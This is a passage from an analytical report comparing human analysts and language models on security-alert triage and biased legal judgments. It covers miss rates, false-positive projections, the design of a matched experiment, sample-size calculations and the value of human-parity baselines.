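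| Alerts including replayed malware | 10 interns | None | Yes, for the attacks | 11% or 34% misses |
| Alerts from a replayed attack | GPT-4.1 in six designs | None | Yes | 3–70% misses |
| Alerts in a simulated company | Gemini 4 | False information from an attacker | Yes | 17% of the attacks it had caught, lost at the first attempt |
| Program code | 8 models | Labels and earlier verdicts | Yes | One model flagged 32 points more code |
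| Program code with notes | 11 model configurations | False assurances | Yes | Detection fell by up to 19 points |

Most pairs of rows can't be compared because their figures measure different things. The fingerprint examiners' 0.15% is the share of non-matching pairs they wrongly judged to match, the digital examiners' 35–62% is the share of traces they overlooked, and the British analysts' figure is a distance between probabilities.

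Several rows give results with and without a misleading input, so they measure its influence, but on different tasks. The 21-point rise in students' errors and the 32-point rise in the code that one model flagged don't show whether students or models are easier to mislead, because the size of the effect also depends on the difficulty of the case and the strength of the cue. Each experiment with planted or false evidence tested either people or models, so none compared the two on the same material.

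In the remaining case, security alerts, people and models both had to decide whether to close an alert or pass it on, and they made the same two kinds of error.

### Five misses in 24 and 91 in 225

Moosmann and colleagues tested 12 analysts, who missed 5 of 24 attack alerts (21%). GPT-4.1 missed 91 of 225 (40.4%) with Direct-Prompt, the best of the five common designs that Tsegai and colleagues compared. The analysts seem to have missed attacks about half as often, but they worked under very different conditions.

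| Condition | 12 analysts | GPT-4.1 with Direct-Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Two, both already blocked | One four-day attack, mostly a website scan |
| Share of alerts that were attacks | 33% | 18% |
| Effort per alert | About five minutes | Up to three searches |
| Evidence | Logs, case records and the company's equipment database | Logs and a list of computers |
| Judgments of each alert | 12 | 1 |

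Some of these differences helped the analysts. They knew the network and could look up what a machine was for, whereas Tsegai and colleagues concede that some events remain ambiguous without information such as an account's role or a record of approved maintenance. But the analysts were also at a disadvantage because they had a time limit and could not consult colleagues.

The human sample is also small. With 5 misses in 24, its 95% interval is 9% to 40.5%, which barely includes the model's miss rate of 40.4%. The model's interval is 34% to 47%. If people and the model had the same true miss rate, a gap this large would still arise by chance about one time in 15. This calculation accounts only for chance, not for differences between the two sets of alerts, which would remain even with more analysts.

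The ranking also depends on which figures we compare, since some pairs favor humans and others favor GPT-4.1. Human miss rates on alerts range from 11%, for interns following a structured process, to 39%, for Moosmann's analysts if their disputed fourth case was a real attack. GPT-4.1's miss rates range from 3% with AIDA to 70% with Chain-of-Verification.

*SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that investigate security incidents, makes a weaker comparison. Averaged over ten runs, its agent missed 14 of 475 real attacks (2.9%) and wrongly flagged 85 of 319 harmless cases (26.6%). *SIR-Bench* compares this with a typical detection rate of 85–90% for human analysts, which it attributes to "SOC operational data" (records from security operations centers) rather than to analysts working on the same cases. Those records probably overstate analysts' detection rate, since an attack that nobody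 noticed is unlikely to appear in them. Real attacks also made up 60% of the agent's cases, a far higher share than a SOC sees.

### Ten attacks in 10,000 alerts

The table shows the expected results if a SOC receives 10,000 alerts, 10 of which are attacks, and each investigator's error rates stay the same. The interns' results are based on their false-positive rates on all the harmless alerts they saw.

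| Investigator | Attacks missed (of 10) | Harmless alerts passed on (of 9,990) | Share of passed-on alerts that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 analysts | 2.1 | 1,457 | 0.5% |
| Interns without a set process | 3.4 | 505 | 1.3% |
| Interns with a structured process | 1.1 | 786 | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 with Direct-Prompt | 4.0 | 10 | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 with AIDA | 0.3 | 117 | 8% |

False positives matter far more at this prevalence than in the original tests. The analysts would produce about 700 false positives for every missed attack, although their 15% false-positive rate looked similar to their 21% miss rate. AIDA catches 3.7 more attacks than Direct-Prompt but passes on 108 more harmless alerts, or about 29 for each extra attack caught. AIDA is therefore the better choice if missing one attack is worse than carrying out 29 unnecessary investigations.

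The rows for people are the least reliable, because people adapt. Analysts would soon stop passing on 15% of their alerts if almost all the alerts they passed on proved harmless, and they might then miss more attacks. A model that classifies each alert separately can't detect that attacks have become rare, but its rates would still change if it received new kinds of harmless alert. Direct-Prompt's false positive rate is based on one false positive in 1,022 alerts, and its 95% interval corresponds to 2 to 55 false positives in the projection.

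The projection also leaves out time and cost. At five minutes each, 10,000 alerts would take analysts 833 hours, or about 104 eight-hour shifts. AIDA took 12.7 seconds and cost about $0.11 per alert, so the same 10,000 would take it 35 hours and cost roughly $1,090. A model that was somewhat worse than analysts at judging each alert could therefore still find more attacks if the analysts could not review every alert.

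### People and models on the same legal cases

Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) made a much more direct comparison in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*. They used simplified versions of six real Polish criminal cases, each with a part suggesting guilt and a part suggesting innocence. In an earlier experiment, 120 people in Poland, including judges, prosecutors and defence attorneys, had rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10. Bessis and colleagues gave English translations of the same cases to GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, with 720 trials for each model.

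Half of the trials presented the incriminating evidence last and half presented it first. The order should not affect the final rating, because the evidence is the same. In some trials, the person or model also gave a preliminary rating after seeing the first part of the evidence. The table shows how much higher the final rating was when the incriminating evidence came last, calculated from the published averages.

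| Who judged | One rating | With a preliminary rating |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.8 points | 1.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 1.2 points | 1.8 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2 points | 0.6 points |

GPT-4o was about as sensitive to the order as people were, and GPT-5.2 was much less sensitive. The effect of order was about a third as large for GPT-5.2 as for people, but its test statistic was larger (71 compared with 54). Repeated answers from one model vary less than answers from different people, so a small effect in a model can be highly statistically significant.

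Giving a preliminary rating affected people and GPT-4o differently. When the evidence of innocence came last, people's final ratings were lower if they had given a preliminary rating (4.0 against 4.5), but GPT-4o's were higher (4.2 against 3.5). A safeguard that requires an early written judgment could therefore work differently in a model than in a person. Asking GPT-5.2 to be prepared to justify its rating roughly doubled its sensitivity to the order of the evidence.

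Bessis and colleagues could detect bias without knowing who was guilty, because a change in ratings caused only by the order is an error whatever the truth. But without knowing the truth, they can't tell whether the people's or the models' ratings were more accurate. The conditions also differed, since the models read a translation and received an extra instruction describing them as a helpful assistant. Bessis and colleagues compare patterns of bias and don't claim that people and models decide in the same way.

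### The same bias with different errors

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang et al., 2026) compared 54 freely downloadable models with published human results on 13 psychological tasks. In one task, participants saw a series of letters and said whether each matched the letter two places earlier. Both people and models wrongly said yes more often to decoys, which repeated a letter from the wrong distance, than to other non-matching letters. But people wrongly said yes to only 7% of these other letters, compared with 33% for the models.

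A researcher who measured only the extra errors on decoys would find the same bias in analysts and models and miss the models' much higher error rate on everything else. Even if a suggestive story led both to accuse more people, their error rates could still differ this much.

Models' stated confidence was also less informative than people's. Given one right and one wrong answer, people were more confident in the right one 71% of the time, compared with 57% for the average model (50% would be chance). For 41 of the models, Hou and colleagues could also measure confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers, and this measure was higher for the right answer 76% of the time. Investigators often rely on their confidence to decide whether to pass a case to a colleague, so it matters which measure a SOC uses.

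The human baseline here is weaker than the one Bessis and colleagues used. Nobody gave the text versions of the tasks to people, and the models could look back at earlier letters, which people had to remember. The models also answered each item only once, so the results can't show how consistent they were. Hou and colleagues did not test any closed models, such as those from OpenAI and Anthropic.

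### Designing a matched test

A fair comparison would give people and models the same cases, each in a clean version and a misleading one. Suppose an outsider copied a customer database. Both versions of the case would include the evidence that points to the outsider, a connection from an unfamiliar address.

| Version | What changes | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing | Conclude that an outsider took the data |
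| Irrelevant remark | A manager mentions the employee's lateness | Reach the same verdict as in the clean version |
| Missing evidence | The records of the backup are gone | Claim less certainty |
| Planted evidence | The login is under the employee's name | Follow up the unfamiliar address before accusing him |

The main result would be influence, meaning the change in the error rate from the clean version of a case to the misleading one. It would be calculated separately for misses and false positives, then compared between people and models. Comparing changes instead of raw error rates reduces the advantage of whichever side finds the cases easier. A study would still need to publish the clean error rates, because an investigator who makes hardly any errors on clean cases has more room to get worse than one who is wrong half the time.

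Each analyst would receive one version of each case, assigned at random, since she would recognise a case she had already seen. A model could judge each version in a separate session with no memory of the others. The experimenter should also vary the order and wording of the possible answers. In *CogBattery*, 37 of the 54 models always made the same bet on their own answers, and Hou and colleagues found that this mostly reflected a preference for a particular answer label.

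Models need to be run more than once on each alert to show whether they miss the same attacks every time. A model that closes each attack in three runs out of ten has the same 30% miss rate as one that always closes the same three attacks out of ten, but rerunning helps only the first model. Tsegai and colleagues ran each design once per alert, so their results don't distinguish between the two.

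Human investigators and models should both be able to answer "inconclusive", under the same scoring rule. In alert triage, an inconclusive answer keeps the alert open, so it is not a miss, but somebody has to spend more time on the alert. The experimenter could publish error rates both with and without inconclusive answers in the denominator, as is done for forensic examiners.

Human investigators and models should also have the same logs and search tools, and the same amount of practice on other cases. Analysts compared with AIDA, for example, should practise on the 170 alerts that Tsegai and colleagues used to adjust its instructions. The test cases should be unpublished, because published ones may be in a model's training data.

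*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help with chemical or biological weapons. For tests with a human baseline, it recommends reporting the number of participants, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, their results, the resources they had, and any differences between their test and the model's. It recommends that developers with no human baseline explain why and offer another reference point, such as expert judgment.

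Moosmann and colleagues published nearly all of this about their analysts. The human range in *SIR-Bench* comes from operational data, so there is no equivalent test to describe. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports with the standard and found that they gave many of the recommended details inconsistently and omitted a few. That finding covers the whole reports, not only their human baselines.

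### How many analysts the test would need

Suppose that analysts miss 20% of attacks in the clean version and that a planted record raises this to 35%. For an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, the number of judgments needed for each version is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

= 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.2275) ÷ 0.0225 ≈ 135.

The two versions together require 270 judgments of attacks. If each analyst judges 24 cases in two hours, and eight of those cases are attacks, the test needs 34 analysts.

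Comparing people with a model takes more analysts than studying people alone, because the model's rates are uncertain too. Suppose that the model misses 20% with or without the planted record. If the model makes only as many judgments as the people, each group must make about 247 judgments with the record and 247 without it, which takes 62 analysts. Running the model many more times would reduce the number of analysts towards 34. If people dropped out at the same rate as in Sunde and Dror's experiment, where 53 of 65 finished, the experimenter would have to recruit between 42 and 76.

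These figures are minimums. Showing each analyst both kinds of version largely cancels out differences in general skill, but not differences in how easily analysts are misled. The cases need to vary as well. Drawing each analyst's eight attacks at random from a pool of 40 would give about seven judgments of each attack and a much better idea of how far the result generalises.

The same 34 analysts would provide 272 judgments of harmless cases in each version, enough to detect a rise in false positives from 10% to about 18%. Each additional misleading version, such as the one with missing evidence, would need another 135 judgments of attacks.

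The test can't include a realistic proportion of attacks. With 10 attacks in 10,000 alerts, analysts would have to judge 270,000 alerts to produce 270 judgments of attacks, which would take 22,500 hours. A separate experiment would have to measure how the rarity of attacks affects analysts.

### Errors that investigators share

A single error rate doesn't show whether different investigators fail on the same cases, which determines how much a second opinion is worth. Suppose that five analysts are each wrong 20% of the time, independently of one another. The majority is wrong when three, four or five of them are:

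10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 5.8%.

If five copies of one model always fail together, their majority is wrong 20% of the time, the same as a single copy. If their errors coincide on half of the cases and are independent on the rest, the majority is wrong about 13% of the time.

The results of Tsegai and colleagues lie between these extremes. All five common designs missed the same 26 of the 225 attack alerts and caught the same 32. If their errors had been independent, their published rates imply that all five would have missed about 9 alerts and caught about 4. Some alerts were therefore hard or easy for GPT-4.1 whichever of these designs it used.

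Majority voting also had mixed effects. Self-Consistency, which takes the majority verdict of three ReAct investigations, made 3 false positives, compared with 15 for a single ReAct investigation. If the three investigations' errors had been independent, the expected number would have been below one. Voting did not reduce misses: Self-Consistency missed 122 attack alerts and a single investigation missed 116. It was unlikely to help, because ReAct missed just over half of the attack alerts and a majority vote improves accuracy only when each voter is right more often than not.

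Adding a second model from another company may not catch many more errors. On 300 alerts, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5 9B each made five errors under AIDA and disagreed on only two alerts, so they must have shared four of their five errors. The shared errors may have been on some of the few attack alerts that were nearly identical to harmless ones.

People also share errors. Thirteen of 29 examiners wrongly excluded the same distorted fingerprint, and American and Israeli analysts made the same mistake about Egypt in 1973. But one model may serve thousands of organisations at once. Suppose an attacker targets 100 companies with a method that deceives 20% of analysts. If the companies rely on independent analysts, about 80 will catch it and can warn the others. If they all rely on one model that always misses 20% of methods, including this one, none will catch it.

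### An average analyst, an expert or a checked team

The human baseline also depends on which people set it. Analysts can differ so much that their average describes nobody, although an average seems the natural baseline for a model that would take over the work of whoever is on shift. In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (2026), three analysts at one security operations center worked through the same queue of alerts. Their agreement was close to what chance would produce, and they escalated 62%, 17% and 24% of the alerts, so a model that escalated the average share would resemble none of them.

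These differences may overstate how far analysts disagree after a proper investigation. The experiment's four analysts made 13,798 decisions in sessions of about 45 minutes. If each had two sessions, as planned, they averaged less than two seconds per alert. One of the comparisons between queues had only an 18% chance of detecting a real difference, so its failure to find one is weak evidence that the queues didn't differ.

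Where an organisation would otherwise ask an expert, a model is better compared with experts than with a low human average, which makes a poor target. However, experimenters often use experts to decide the correct answers. When a senior analyst labels the alerts, a model that disagrees with her counts as wrong even if it is right, and her own accuracy can't be measured. Testing experts therefore requires ground truth that doesn't depend on their judgement, such as planted attacks.

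Real work often involves a second person, and Moosmann's results for each analyst allow a rough estimate of how a pair would do. If two of the 12 analysts, picked at random, judged each alert separately and passed it on when either thought it was an attack, they would miss about 3% of the attacks, compared with 21% for a single analyst. They would also pass on about 27% of the harmless alerts, compared with 15%. These figures count blank answers as errors. The estimate is based on two attacks, and colleagues who talk to each other might make the same mistakes, as the FBI's examiners did with the Madrid fingerprint.

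When an organisation is deciding whether to deploy a model, the most useful baseline is its current process. If two people check every closed alert, the model should be compared with the pair. If junior analysts close alerts alone, a model that makes fewer errors than a junior analyst is an improvement, even if an expert would do better. Research papers aren't written for one particular organisation, so they should report the spread of individual results as well as the average.

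### Human parity as a standard

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object to comparing models with humans in this way. They describe a convention in machine learning, citing Wei and others (2025), of treating a problem as solved when a system working alone beats a human baseline. They argue that this steers developers towards replacing people, and that researchers should measure how much better people do with the system's help. In research they cite, improving a model's accuracy when working alone reduced the performance of the people using it, who found the model harder to predict.

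Some arithmetic supports part of their case. Suppose an analyst misses 20% of attacks and a model misses 40%. The model is useless if it has to match the analyst. But if an alert goes forward whenever either of them flags it, and their errors are independent, together they miss only 8%. If the model misses every attack the analyst misses, the combined rate stays at 20%. If the analyst accepts the model's verdict every time, the rate rises to 40%.

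*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 security practitioners from 17 organisations who had used language models. Their concern had shifted from false positives to attacks that analysts would miss by relying too much on a model. Most rejected models for core decisions such as incident analysis, but they also said competitive pressure left them little choice about adopting the technology. The interviews recorded the opinions of people already interested in the subject and didn't measure how often analysts defer to a model.

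Kulveit and colleagues still recommend testing models alone as a first stage that takes few resources, and they accept that self-driving cars need such tests. Alert triage needs them for a similar reason. When a model closes an alert and nobody looks at it again, the model has worked alone, so its own miss rate is the relevant one. For the alerts it passes on, the result depends on the model and the analyst together.

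The matched test could cover both situations by adding a group of analysts who see the model's verdict before giving their own. Both human groups would then add uncertainty to the comparison, so the test would need about 62 analysts in each group to detect a 15-point difference in how far the planted record misled them.
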